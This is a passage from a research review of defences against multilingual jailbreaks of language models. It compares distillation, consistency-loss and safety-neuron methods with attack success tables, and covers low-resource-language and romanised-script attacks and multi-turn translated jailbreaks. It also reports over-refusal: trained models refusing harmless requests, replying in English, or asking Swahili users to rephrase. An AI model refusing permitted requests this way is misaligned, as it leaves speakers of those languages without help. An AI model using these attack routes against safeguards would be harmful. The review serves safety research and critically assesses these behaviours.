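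Suppose someone asks in Javanese how to read a colleague's private email. MSD would use this request as follows:

1. The student receives only the Javanese request.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, receives the Javanese request, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Javanese.
3. Either the student or the teacher writes an answer.
4. At each token of that answer, the program compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's.
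5. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

With *S*(*v*) and *T*(*v*) as the probabilities that the student and teacher give to token *v*, the difference at one position is

*D* = Σᵥ *S*(*v*) log [ *S*(*v*) / *T*(*v*) ]

*D* is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities to every token. It is large when a token, such as the first word of a helpful answer to the email request, is likely under the student but very unlikely under the teacher.

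In the off-policy version, the teacher writes the answer in step 3, so the student practises on good answers. In the on-policy version, the student writes the answer and gets corrections for its own mistakes. If it starts explaining how to get into the mailbox, for example, the teacher's probabilities show how to continue from that bad start, perhaps by breaking off and refusing.

The method depends on the teacher being safer than the student, and Qin and colleagues checked this on MultiJail. Qwen3-8B's average attack success rate was 5.68% with the English request and the instruction in its prompt, and 21.68% without them. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 3.75% and 21.21%. The effect is much larger than the one Zhang, Yu and colleagues found when they gave Qwen3 its own English reasoning, possibly because the teacher also has the English request in its prompt while it writes the answer.

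### Giving more weight to the words that decide a refusal

Most tokens in a refusal have little to do with safety, so MSD gives each position a weight. One part of the weight measures how sure the teacher is:

*a* = 1 − *H* / log *K*

Here *H* is the entropy of the teacher's *K* = 32 most likely tokens, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability among them. If the teacher is certain of one token, *a* is 1, and if it considers all 32 equally likely, *a* is 0. The other part measures how far the student disagrees:

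*b* = 1 − *S*(*v*\*)

where *v*\* is the teacher's most likely token. The weight is *w* = *a* × *b*, which the program rescales so that the weights in each answer average 1. The training loss is the average of *w* × *D* over the answer.

Suppose the teacher predicts "cannot" as the next word with high confidence, *a* = 0.95, and the student gives that word a probability of 0.1. Then *b* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.86 before rescaling. At an ordinary connecting word, *a* might be 0.7 and the student's probability 0.8, which gives *w* = 0.14. The first position would count about six times as much as the second.

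Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o mark which parts of 1,000 answers contributed directly to the safety decision. In Qwen3, tokens in those parts had an average weight of 0.189, compared with 0.112 for the others. The weighting helped on all four models tested, but most of the improvement came from the distillation. On Llama-3, for example, on-policy distillation without the weights cut the attack success rate from 21.21% to 3.33%, and adding the weights lowered it to 2.03%.

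### Results in trained and untrained languages

Qin and colleagues trained MSD on XSafety requests in the same four languages they used in their test of MPO. The table gives attack success rates in percent, and incoherent or irrelevant answers again count as successful attacks.

| Language | In training data | Llama-3, before | Llama-3, off-policy | Llama-3, on-policy | Qwen3, before | Qwen3, off-policy | Qwen3, on-policy |
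|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | 2.54 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 13.65 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Chinese | yes | 10.79 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 6.35 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Arabic | yes | 11.43 | 1.59 | 1.27 | 12.70 | 1.90 | 3.81 |
| Bengali | yes | 13.97 | 0.63 | 2.22 | 22.22 | 4.76 | 3.81 |
| Italian | no | 22.54 | 2.86 | 1.27 | 13.97 | 1.59 | 1.90 |
| Vietnamese | no | 13.65 | 1.27 | 1.59 | 10.48 | 2.22 | 0.95 |
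| Korean | no | 17.46 | 1.90 | 1.27 | 13.33 | 2.86 | 2.22 |
| Thai | no | 10.79 | 2.22 | 1.90 | 9.52 | 2.86 | 1.90 |
| Swahili | no | 69.52 | 6.03 | 4.13 | 94.92 | 63.81 | 67.62 |
| Javanese | no | 39.37 | 11.11 | 5.08 | 19.68 | 17.46 | 16.83 |
| Average | | 21.21 | 2.92 | 2.03 | 21.68 | 9.90 | 10.04 |

On Llama-3, the safer behaviour carried over to six languages absent from the training data, where on-policy training cut the average from 28.9% to 2.5%. Both versions of MSD had lower ten-language averages than the best earlier methods in the comparison, rDPO on Llama-3 (6.09%) and MPO on Qwen3 (12.44%). On-policy training also beat off-policy training on Llama-2-7B (2.48% against 8.86%) and Qwen2.5-7B (5.94% against 10.41%).

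After either kind of training, 64% to 68% of Qwen3's Swahili answers counted as failures, but only 6.67% of its answers were unsafe. The rest of the failures were incoherent. In one example, the original model misread a Swahili request about prostituting a relative as a question about wedding contributions. After MSD, the model recognised in its English reasoning that the request was harmful, but its Swahili answer was still nonsense.

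Incoherent answers don't explain the Javanese result, because Qin and colleagues report that they were negligible outside Swahili. Qwen3's Javanese rate barely fell on MultiJail, but it fell from 18.0% to between 3% and 4% on requests from PKU-SafeRLHF. Transfer to an untrained language can evidently depend on the type of request as well as the language.

MSD's lead over other methods also depends on the judge. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with GPT-4o as judge, Qwen3's average attack success rate was 6.54% after off-policy MSD and 9.12% after SDRRL, an earlier method that trains on translations of the model's English answers. When GPT-5.5 judged the same answers, the rates were 4.81% and 4.61%. The improvement over the untrained model was large with every judge.

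### What the teacher needs to see

The English request and the instruction to reason in English work best together. On Llama-3, on-policy training with both gave an attack success rate of 2.03% and a score of 48.16% on a 15-language exam, almost the same as the original model's 48.17%. Without the instruction, the attack success rate was 6.98% and the exam score fell to 30.31%. With the instruction but not the English request, the attack success rate was 8.00% and the exam score was 34.56%.

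Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal was even worse, raising the attack success rate to 11.55% and lowering the exam score to 18.58%. Qin and colleagues suggest that the student then learns a shortcut to the refusal instead of the behaviour behind it. Qwen3 kept its exam score under all of these conditions, so the drop may be another example of how easily Llama-3 loses general ability.

The teacher has to stay fixed, like MPO's English target. When the teacher was gradually updated with the student's changes, Qwen3's attack success rate rose to 35.49% at the fastest update rate tested. The anchor language mattered less. Chinese worked slightly worse than English as the anchor for Qwen3, even though the original model was safer in Chinese, so a model's safety rate in a language may not be enough to identify the best anchor.

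MSD mostly preserved general ability, and some of Qwen3's scores rose. With off-policy training, Qwen3's average on multilingual school mathematics problems rose from 64.87% to 75.53%. The original model scored only 51.6% in English, well below its 68.4% in Bengali, so much of this gain may come from better formatting or more complete answers rather than better mathematics. Off-policy training raised the English score to 83.6%.

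The method doesn't require written answers, but a developer still needs access to the weights, good translations of the requests, and a model that already refuses reliably in English. Generating answers during training also takes time. One pass over the data took about three hours for Qwen3 on a single GPU, roughly twice as long as DPO. When each method was limited to 30 minutes of training, on-policy MSD still did much better than DPO, at 10.96% against 20.49%.

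Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher may refuse too much. They refer to tests on harmless requests but report no refusal rates. Over-refusal matters here because Llama-3 became safer than its own teacher, at 2.03% against 3.75%. This may be because minimising *D* tends to concentrate the student on the teacher's most common behaviour, so a teacher that usually refuses could produce a student that almost always does. XSafety includes some mild requests that a good teacher would answer, which may limit this effect.

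### English answers and a shared internal direction

In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use written answers, but only in English. The group, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the National University of Singapore and Peking University, started with 2,835 English requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with a safe and an unsafe answer. They had GPT-4o translate only the requests into nine languages.

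Training combines ordinary DPO on the English pairs with a consistency loss. For each request, the program takes the model's internal state at the last token in each of the ten languages. A small trainable layer turns each state into a vector, which the program scales to length 1. The ten vectors form the columns of a matrix.

The singular values of this matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how strongly the columns extend along a set of perpendicular directions. If all ten columns point the same way, σ₁ is √10 and the others are zero. If the columns are all perpendicular to one another, every singular value is 1. The consistency loss for one request is

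*C* = −log [ exp(σ₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(σⱼ/τ) ]

where the constant τ controls how strict the loss is. *C* shrinks as σ₁ grows relative to the rest, so training pushes all the languages towards a single direction at once.

With English and Swahili as the only languages and τ = 0.2, perpendicular columns would give two singular values of 1 and a loss of 0.69. If the cosine of the angle between the columns rose to 0.5, the singular values would be about 1.22 and 0.71, and the loss would fall to 0.07. At a cosine of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.005.

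The model learns what is safe from DPO in English, not from the consistency loss. The hope is that a Swahili request with the same internal direction as its English version will get the same kind of answer. The table shows the percentage of safe answers to 180 other requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, before | English DPO | DPO and consistency | Gemma-2-9B, before | English DPO | DPO and consistency |
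|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.33 | 99.44 | 99.44 | 95.56 | 95.00 | 98.33 |
| Bengali | 53.33 | 70.56 | 95.00 | 92.22 | 91.98 | 95.56 |
| Swahili | 6.11 | 7.22 | 92.78 | 94.44 | 90.91 | 95.56 |
| Urdu | 33.89 | 50.56 | 92.78 | 93.89 | 92.51 | 97.22 |
| Pashto | 21.11 | 30.00 | 91.11 | 41.11 | 48.66 | 95.00 |
| Kurdish | 12.22 | 17.22 | 97.22 | 18.89 | 16.58 | 95.00 |
| Average, ten languages | 59.55 | 66.44 | 95.94 | 81.78 | 81.52 | 96.83 |

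English DPO did little for the weakest languages, much as in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. Adding the consistency loss raised every language above 90%. The method worked about as well on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The group estimates that it used 1.8 million tokens of training data, compared with about 15 million for MPO.

Bu and colleagues also tested five MultiJail languages that were not in the training data: Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese. On Qwen2.5, the average attack success rate in these languages fell from 8.06% to 3.62% with English DPO and to 0.51% with the consistency loss. These rates aren't comparable with those for MSD. Before any training, Qwen2.5's rate in Swahili was 30.79% in this study and 99.05% in Qin and colleagues' study, probably because only Qin and colleagues counted incoherent answers as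 successful attacks.

### Safe answers from a model that has not understood

Some of the improvement seems to come from behaviour that makes the model less useful to Swahili and Bengali speakers. Bu and colleagues report that the trained model often answers in English when a request is in a low-resource language, and that it sometimes blocks a harmful request because it cannot interpret the request with confidence. In one example, it replied in English to a Swahili request, saying that the question seemed to be in Swahili and asking the user to rephrase it in English or another language. That reply is safe, but the model would be of little use to a Swahili speaker if it treated ordinary questions the same way.

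To test the effect of bad translations, Bu and colleagues corrupted 30% of the translated requests by cutting sentences short or inserting irrelevant text. Qwen2.5 still gave safe answers 96.56% of the time, but its score on a multilingual exam fell from 55.16% before training to 45.84%, compared with 52.66% after training on clean translations. They conclude that safety training tolerates noise in the translations. But the model may also have learned to treat almost any text in these languages like a harmful English request. Every training request had drawn at least one unsafe answer, so the data contained few or no ordinary requests to discourage this.

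The group report no test on harmless requests. Their exam results are only indirect evidence, and they differ between the two models. Qwen2.5's multilingual score fell by 2.5 points with clean translations, while Gemma's rose from 49.25% to 54.61%. English scores hardly changed.

The main experiments apply the consistency loss to the final layer, which handles more language-specific information. Applying it to middle layers preserved multilingual ability better but improved safety less. A stricter loss that directly compared every pair of languages gave 98.05% safe answers but cut the exam score to 45.92%.

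This method requires access to the weights, translated requests and English answer pairs. The model doesn't need to start well aligned in English, since DPO supplies that training. However, the consistency loss helped less when combined with weaker kinds of English training, so the quality of the English safety training limits how much the other languages can gain.

### Adjusting the neurons that languages share

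Related methods are designed to find the parts of a model that produce refusals in several languages and train only those parts. They still use safe answers in several languages, so they don't reduce the amount of data needed, but they are meant to do less damage to the rest of the model.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for "safety neurons" in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They work at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, the National University of Singapore, Harbin Institute of Technology and Nanjing University. They defined a neuron as one row or column of the weights that control attention. They switched off each neuron in turn and measured how much the model's output changed on 802 jailbreak requests with safe answers and 1,000 ordinary requests with normal answers. In each layer, they took the 3% of neurons that mattered most for the jailbreak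 requests and excluded any that were also in the top 3% for the ordinary ones. A language's shared neurons are those that remain both in that language and in English.

Switching off each language's own safety neurons raised Qwen3's average attack success rate on MultiJail from 19.86% to 52.43%. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 22.54%. Switching off the safety neurons shared with English had a weaker effect, raising the rate outside English from 22.12% to 33.97% in Qwen3 and from 35.08% to 40.74% in Llama. Much of the refusal behaviour therefore seems to depend on neurons outside the shared set, although the paper describes other languages as relying strictly on the neurons they share with English.

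Zhang, Xie and colleagues translated the 802 English requests and their safe answers into the target languages for training. They then updated only the English safety neurons, less than 0.6% of the model's parameters, so that the model would use more of them in other languages. In describing their results, they emphasise that general ability survived and don't mention refusals of harmless requests. Miao and colleagues use a similar method, also with translated answers, but target connected pathways across layers instead of separate neurons.

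Some of the same researchers later took a different approach. Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, dropped English as the reference point and looked for neurons common to English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali. The team is based mainly at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, with partners at four other universities. They examined the outputs of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention has combined information from the text. For each output, they calculated

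score = *z*(Δ/ρ) + *z*(Δ)

where Δ is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, ρ is the typical spread within each group, and *z* rescales the result so that different parts of the model are comparable. They kept the 5,000 highest-scoring outputs in each language. The safety kernel consists of those on all six lists, about 0.12% of the outputs examined in Qwen3 and 0.15% in Llama.

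Switching off the kernel raised Qwen3's attack success rate on MultiJail from 16.40% to 69.05%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen outputs raised it only to 17.57%. Xie and colleagues then used LoRA to train the models on harmful requests and safe answers in several languages, with the added weights affecting only the kernel. The table compares this with other choices of what to train, showing attack success rates and scores on school mathematics problems, both in percent.

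| Outputs that training can change | Qwen3, attack success | Qwen3, mathematics | Llama, attack success | Llama, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.40 | 56.0 | 26.51 | 47.0 |
| All | 5.50 | 44.4 | 4.71 | 38.1 |
| English safety neurons, same number as kernel | 8.31 | 45.0 | 6.77 | 43.9 |
| Safety neurons of any of the six languages | 6.35 | 58.5 | 4.87 | 46.2 |
| Safety kernel | 7.52 | 58.0 | 5.30 | 46.1 |

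Ordinary LoRA gave the lowest attack success rates but lowered each model's mathematics score by about ten points. Restricting the changes to the kernel avoided most or all of that loss but gave slightly higher attack success rates. Using the safety neurons of any of the six languages worked at least as well on both measures, so the benefit seems to come from confining training to safety-related outputs, whether or not all the languages share them.

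In Vietnamese, Javanese, German, Japanese and Russian, which were not used to find the kernel, training cut the average attack success rate from 14.41% to 8.95% on Qwen3 and from 18.67% to 4.76% on Llama. The paper doesn't state whether these languages were also left out of the fine-tuning data.

Xie and colleagues also compared their method with that of Zhang, Xie and colleagues on MultiJail requests in English, Chinese, Korean and Bengali. The results on Llama were nearly equal, with the average falling from 29.44% to 4.35% with the kernel and 4.41% with the neurons shared with English. On Gemma-2-9B, the kernel did better, at 1.35% against 2.78%. Other figures in the comparison need caution. For example, the four rates listed for Llama with SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, are identical on AdvBench and MultiJail, probably because of a copying error.

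The kernel can also work without fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues recorded its average activations while a model wrote safe refusals in English and Chinese, then added those activations to the kernel as the model processed requests in other languages. This lowered the average attack success rate from 20.21% to 11.96% on Qwen3, but only from 35.98% to 30.69% on Llama. The procedure requires access to the model's internal activations and examples of safe refusals. It also adds the same refusal signal whether or not a request is harmful. The researchers do not report how often either version of their method refuses harmless requests.

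## How much of the gap the defences closed

The absolute language gap is the rate of harmful answers in a weaker language minus the rate in English. The relative gap is the first rate divided by the second. A defence can narrow one gap without narrowing the other.

MPO narrowed the absolute gap on Llama-3.1 but widened the relative gap. Before training, attacks succeeded 14.6% of the time in English and 43.7% on average in Bengali and Swahili. Afterwards the rates were 2.2% and 11.6%. The difference fell from 29 percentage points to 9, while the ratio rose from 3 to about 5. The ratio rose because MPO cut the English rate by 85% and the Bengali and Swahili rate by 73%.

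The absolute gap is more useful for estimating harm because it gives the number of extra harmful answers per hundred requests. It is also less sensitive to small changes in scoring. Llama's English rate after MPO represents only 7 answers out of 315, so if the judge model scored three or four of them differently, the ratio would change greatly and the difference by about one point. The ratio still shows whether the speakers a defence was meant for gained proportionally as much as English speakers did.

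Either gap can also narrow because results in English get worse. When Qin and colleagues ran MPO on the older Llama-3, the average rate in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese fell from 41.0% to 19.8%, while the English rate rose from 2.5% to 5.4%. The ratio fell from 16 to under 4, but it would have been almost 8 if the English rate had stayed at 2.5%.

### The defences side by side

The table applies both measures to the main defences that change how a chatbot answers. Rates are in percent, with the rate before the defence given first. The comparison languages are low-resource ones where the study included any. For MCD, the table uses Irish, the worst language for Qwen2.5 on that test, and the first figure is the rate with the written safety prompt. For E-Proxy, the English column holds the average for English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. A dash marks a value that can't be calculated from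 the averages.

| Defence and model | Test set | Judge | Comparison languages | English | Comparison languages, rate | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Defense, ChatGPT | MultiJail | GPT-4 | all nine | 0.6 → – | 10.2 → 4.0 | 9.6 → – | 16 → – |
| Think-in-English prompt, ChatGPT | XSafety, three categories | ChatGPT | Chinese, Russian, Japanese, French | – | 16.8 → 9.7 | – | – |
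| E-Proxy, Llama3-8B | MultiJail | Llama Guard | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | 2.9 → 0.2 | 25.1 → 0.1 | 22.2 → 0 | 8.8 → 0.7 |
| MPO, Llama-3.1-8B | MultiJail | GPT-4o | Bengali, Swahili | 14.6 → 2.2 | 43.7 → 11.6 | 29.1 → 9.4 | 3.0 → 5.2 |
| MPO, Gemma-2-9B | MultiJail | GPT-4o | Bengali, Swahili | 2.5 → 0.6 | 17.5 → 12.2 | 14.9 → 11.6 | 6.9 → 19 |
| MPO with Chinese anchor, Qwen2.5-7B | MultiJail | GPT-4o | Bengali, Swahili | 12.7 → 7.3 | 85.6 → 73.0 | 72.9 → 65.7 | 6.7 → 10 |
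| MCD, Qwen2.5-7B | AdvBench | Llama Guard 2 | Irish | 2 → 2 | 56 → 14 | 54 → 12 | 28 → 7 |
| English DPO with consistency loss, Qwen2.5-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | GPT-4o | Bengali, Swahili | 6.7 → 0.6 | 70.3 → 6.1 | 63.6 → 5.6 | 10.5 → 10.9 |
| On-policy MSD, Llama-3-8B | MultiJail | GPT-4o | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | 2.5 → 0.6 | 41.0 → 3.8 | 38.4 → 3.2 | 16 → 6 |
| On-policy MSD, Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | GPT-4o | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | 13.7 → 1.0 | 45.6 → 29.4 | 32.0 → 28.5 | 3.3 → 31 |

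The absolute gap shrank in every row that has one, but the amount varied widely, evidently depending as much on the model as on the method. E-Proxy closed the gap completely, though on a test that could not detect over-refusal. MPO closed about two-thirds of it on Llama-3.1, a fifth on Gemma-2 and a tenth on Qwen2.5. MSD closed more than nine-tenths on Llama-3 and about a tenth on Qwen3.

All of the narrowing in Qwen3's gap comes from Swahili. In Bengali and Javanese together, the rate fell from 21.0% to 10.3%, but the English rate fell further, so the absolute gap grew from 7.3 points to 9.4. Most of the remaining Swahili failures are incoherent answers that give an attacker nothing useful. The remaining Swahili gap is mainly due to Qwen3's weaker ability in the language, and closing it would probably take more Swahili text, not more safety data.

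The table excludes guard models such as MLJailDe because their tests measure how many requests the classifier flags, not how many harmful answers reach a user. If a guard catches 97% of jailbreak prompts, fewer than 3% would succeed, because the chatbot behind it would refuse some of the rest.

### Why a lower figure doesn't mean a better defence

The "before" figures can differ widely between laboratories. Zhao and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both tested the untrained Qwen2.5-7B on MultiJail, used GPT-4o as the judge and counted irrelevant answers as successful attacks. Yet in Bengali one group found an attack success rate of 73.02% and the other 34.92%. Neither paper explains this difference, which is larger than the effect of most defences in the table. It may come from the settings used to generate answers, the translation of the answers or the version of GPT-4o.

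Changing the judge alone can move an attack success rate by several points. Qin and colleagues had three judges label the same answers to requests from PKU-SafeRLHF. Before MPO, Qwen3's attack success rate, averaged over ten languages, was 22.1% with GPT-4o as judge, 17.2% with GPT-5.5 and 19.6% with the Chinese model GLM-5.2. After MPO, the rates were 9.1%, 5.3% and 5.9%. The drops of 13.0, 11.9 and 13.7 points varied much less than the rates. Before-and-after comparisons within one study are therefore fairly trustworthy, unlike comparisons of "after" figures from different studies.

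Qin and colleagues also had five people check 1,956 answers. The checkers agreed with GPT-4o more than 97% of the time, but they read English translations, as in the 2023 checks. E-Proxy used Llama Guard and MCD used Llama Guard 2, both of which are harder to trust outside English. Nobody checked Llama Guard 2 in Irish, the language in the table.

Researchers have compared only a few methods under the same conditions. Zhang, Guo and colleagues compared E-Proxy with translated data and a version of Self-Defense, and Qin and colleagues compared MSD with MPO and ten others. In both comparisons, the researchers' own method performed best. No test has included both E-Proxy and MSD, the two methods with the lowest remaining rates on a Llama model.

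### Languages inside and outside the training data

The original results for E-Proxy and MPO come from languages in the training data. No developer can train on thousands of languages, so the results for unseen languages are better evidence of how widely a defence could work.

Qin and colleagues provide the best evidence on transfer to unseen languages, since six of their ten test languages were absent from the training data. On Llama-3, MSD worked about as well in unseen low-resource languages as in Bengali, the only low-resource language it was trained on. It cut the average attack success rate for Swahili and Javanese from 54.4% to 4.6%. Other methods transferred far less well. ORPO, for example, cut the Bengali rate to 2.86% but left Swahili at 77.46%, higher than before training.

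Training could make the two Qwen models less safe in unseen languages. MPO cut Qwen2.5's rate in Bengali from 34.92% to 16.51%, but raised it from 15.56% to 31.43% in Javanese and from 6.67% to 13.33% in Thai. On Qwen3, all eleven methods that Qin and colleagues compared with their own raised the Javanese rate on MultiJail above the untrained model's 19.68%. A few of these increases are small enough to be chance, but ordinary training on safe answers raised the rate to 35.87%. The same training lowered the Bengali rate to 8.89%, so a developer who checked only Bengali would have concluded that it had worked.

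It is unclear why Llama-3 passes its new behaviour on to other languages and Qwen3 doesn't. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained three open models on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini and also found that the effect on unseen languages depended on the model. Miao and colleagues conclude that safety learned from high-resource data doesn't reliably transfer to other languages unless training includes some data in those languages.

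*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports a similar result for European languages. However, its balanced training set of 12 languages had 34,668 examples, twelve times as many as the 2,889 in its English-only set, so some of the multilingual version's advantage could come from the larger amount of data.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues reported the most impressive result for an unseen language. They trained Qwen3 to act on its own reasoning, and its Swahili rate fell from 62.86% to 1.27%. The same model started at 94.92% in Swahili in Qin and colleagues' tests, so the two studies must have measured different things, and another group needs to replicate the 1.27% result.

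### The gap in newer tests and newer models

Two studies from the summer of 2026 found very large gaps in models without any of these defences. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) took 385 harmful requests from AdvBench, wrote a harmless counterpart to each, and translated both sets with Google Translate. The test set covers 18 languages in four tiers, from English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French at the top to Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese at the bottom. With plain translations, the average attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 8% in the top tier to over 70% in the bottom two. The rate was 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. In the bottom tier, Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 55% and Aya Expanse, a model built for many languages, about 35%.

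Safety dropped sharply between the second and third tiers. Ifebi and colleagues also rewrote the requests in three other ways, for example by mixing languages or changing the script, and counted the combinations of language and rewriting in which a model mostly refused. For Llama, the share was 80% in the first tier, 75% in the second and 31% in the third, which consists of Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili. The other two models showed a similar drop. Languages with plenty of data can be vulnerable too. Llama complied with 97% of Chinese requests and 99% of Korean requests when they were spelled in Latin letters. The defences in the table have mostly been tested on requests in a language's usual script, so their results may not carry over to romanised requests.

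These rates probably overstate the danger. Ifebi and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever a classifier did not label the answer a refusal, so a harmless reply to a misunderstood request would count. They filtered out incoherent answers by language, characters and length, but did not check whether the remaining answers made sense. The earlier results suggest that much of the 96% they report for Qwen2.5 in Swahili is nonsense.

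The other study, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked at activations in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each language, the researchers subtracted the model's average activation for safe prompts from its average for harmful ones. With *r* as the resulting direction in English and *t* as the one in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili, the share of the English refusal signal that survives is

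retained signal = 100 × (*r* · *t*) / (*r* · *r*)

A value of 100 would mean that a harmful prompt moves the model as far towards refusal as it does in English. For Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 in the four languages, 11 of the 12 values were below 10, and the exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27. Six values were negative, which means that harmful prompts moved the model slightly away from refusal in those cases. The values come from a single layer and predict behaviour only loosely, since a model may refuse in Hausa through a different mechanism from the one it uses in English. They still make it less likely that the high rates in *Minionese* are only an artefact of the judge.

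According to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, the somewhat larger Qwen2.5-14B had the same problem, complying with 4.9% of harmful requests in English and 61.5% in Yoruba.

All three papers appeared in 2026, but the Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse models they use are small and date from 2024. The papers show that the gap persists in models people can still download, but leave open whether the best current models have it too.

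Commercial chatbots seem to have a smaller gap when the attacker only translates a request. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven chatbots, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Every model had its lowest jailbreak rate in English, but only DeepSeek-V3 exceeded 10% in any language, with 13.0% in Swahili and 17.4% in isiZulu. The differences between languages were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the rates are equal, because the test used only 47 requests from MultiJail, chosen for the quality of their machine translations, and DeepSeek-V3's 17.4% amounts to about eight answers.

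Marx and Dunaiski's new figures don't show progress in Swahili. They infer that guardrails have improved because they cite a 2023 rate of 83.49% for ChatGPT in Swahili, but Deng and colleagues measured 7.94% for plain Swahili requests. The averages Deng and colleagues reported came near 80% only when a jailbreak text preceded each request.

In machine-translated conversations of several turns, the gap reversed. On average, the seven models gave harmful answers in 72.7% of the English conversations, 62.3% of the Swahili ones and 45.7% of the isiXhosa ones. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower rates mostly to poor translation. Native isiXhosa speakers who wrote their own messages to three of the models had a higher success rate, 58.0%, but English speakers still had the highest, 88.1%.

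The Stanford study by Zhang, Patel and colleagues is still the broadest evidence on newer models. Over a third of the configurations it tested were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. The gap now depends on the model and can no longer be assumed. Judging by Yong and colleagues' 2025 review, few developers' system reports would help a buyer tell which models have it.

### From experiments to released models

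Of these defences, translated safety data has most clearly moved from research into released models. Alibaba built its guard models Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard partly on such data, and SeaLLM-v2's training data included safety examples in Southeast Asian languages. Qwen3Guard still screens prompts less accurately in less common languages than in English.

E-Proxy, MPO, MCD and MSD come from university groups that trained or steered other organisations' open models, so their experiments can't show whether a company has adopted a method. The code for MPO, MCD and MSD is public, so a developer could use any of them without announcing it.

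Zhao and colleagues say that the developers of the three models they started from, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, consider the study's target languages out of scope and call for further safety work before anyone uses the models in those languages. That can hardly apply to Chinese in Qwen2.5, but for Bengali and Swahili it leaves the safety work to whoever builds a product on the model. That developer would have to repeat the tests, because MPO's effect varied so much among the three models.

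## Refusals of harmless requests

A model can lower its attack success rate by refusing more requests of all kinds, and this improves its score under the usual rules. Deng and colleagues instructed their judge model to count any refusal as safe, and the tests of MPO and MSD use the same labels, so a model that answered every request with a clear refusal in Swahili would get a perfect score.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in Swahili and 100 harmless ones that look similar, and two developers each retrain it.

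| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 5 |
| A, which recognises harm better | 10 | 6 |
| B, which refuses three-quarters of what it used to answer | 10 | 76 |

Both developers can report that attack success fell from 40% to 10%, but model B is now nearly useless for this kind of question.

Neuwinger and colleagues found a similar contrast between two real models. Across 60 languages, translated harmful requests succeeded 0.4% of the time against both OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. When the researchers replaced the harmful details with harmless ones, GPT-OSS refused 31.8% of the requests and Qwen3.5 refused 3.5%.

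### Refusals, lost ability and unusable answers

Defences can make a model less useful in ways other than over-refusal. Training can damage the model's abilities, so that it gets answers wrong, or the model may reply in the wrong language or incoherently. Papers on these defences often treat these problems as a single loss of "utility", but the remedies differ. Harmless training examples can reduce over-refusal, gentler training can protect abilities, and a model that writes poor Swahili probably needs more Swahili text.

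When Qin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with rDPO, its score on a Swahili multiple-choice exam fell from 36.43% to 3.20%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on school mathematics problems in Swahili stayed at 30.40%, so the model could evidently still read and reason about Swahili text. It must often have failed to pick any of the four exam options, but the score doesn't show whether it refused or answered in some other form. The English exam score fell only from 62.46% to 57.41%, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed most of the damage.

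Training a model to refuse can also reduce its ability to answer correctly, mainly in low-resource languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* rated the correctness of answers from 1 to 5. In high-resource languages, the original 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 3.93, and the four versions trained to refuse averaged 3.32 to 3.95. In low-resource languages, the original averaged 2.67 and the trained versions 1.14 to 1.71.

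Answers in the wrong language are easy to overlook because most of these studies translate every answer into English before judging it, which hides the language the user received. Deng and colleagues noticed that Llama2-chat understood requests in other languages but mostly replied in English, which limits its use to people who read English. The model that Bu and colleagues trained with a consistency loss also often replied in English to requests in low-resource languages.

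### Testing with harmless requests that look harmful

Most ordinary requests are too easy for a test of over-refusal, since even a very cautious model will answer them. The standard test, XSTest, has 250 handwritten safe prompts that contain alarming words. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes how the test pairs safe prompts, such as one about how to "kill a process" on a computer, with unsafe ones. A model that refuses both is reacting to the word "kill". *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) calls this lexical overfitting and describes a much larger test, OR-Bench, with 80,000 harmless prompts that seem toxic.

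Translation can remove what makes such prompts difficult. German speakers normally "end" a process (*beenden*), so a natural German translation has no alarming word, and a literal one sounds strange. A bad translation can also make a harmless prompt harmful, for example by turning a question about photographing one's children into one about hitting them. Refusing would then be reasonable but would still count as a fault in the test.

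The program that counts refusals may also miss them in other languages, which can make a model look more helpful than it is. OR-Bench's detector was built for English, so the legal study added French and German refusal phrases. The researchers took these from the models' own answers instead of translating the English list, because a model refusing in German may not use a direct translation of "I'm sorry, but".

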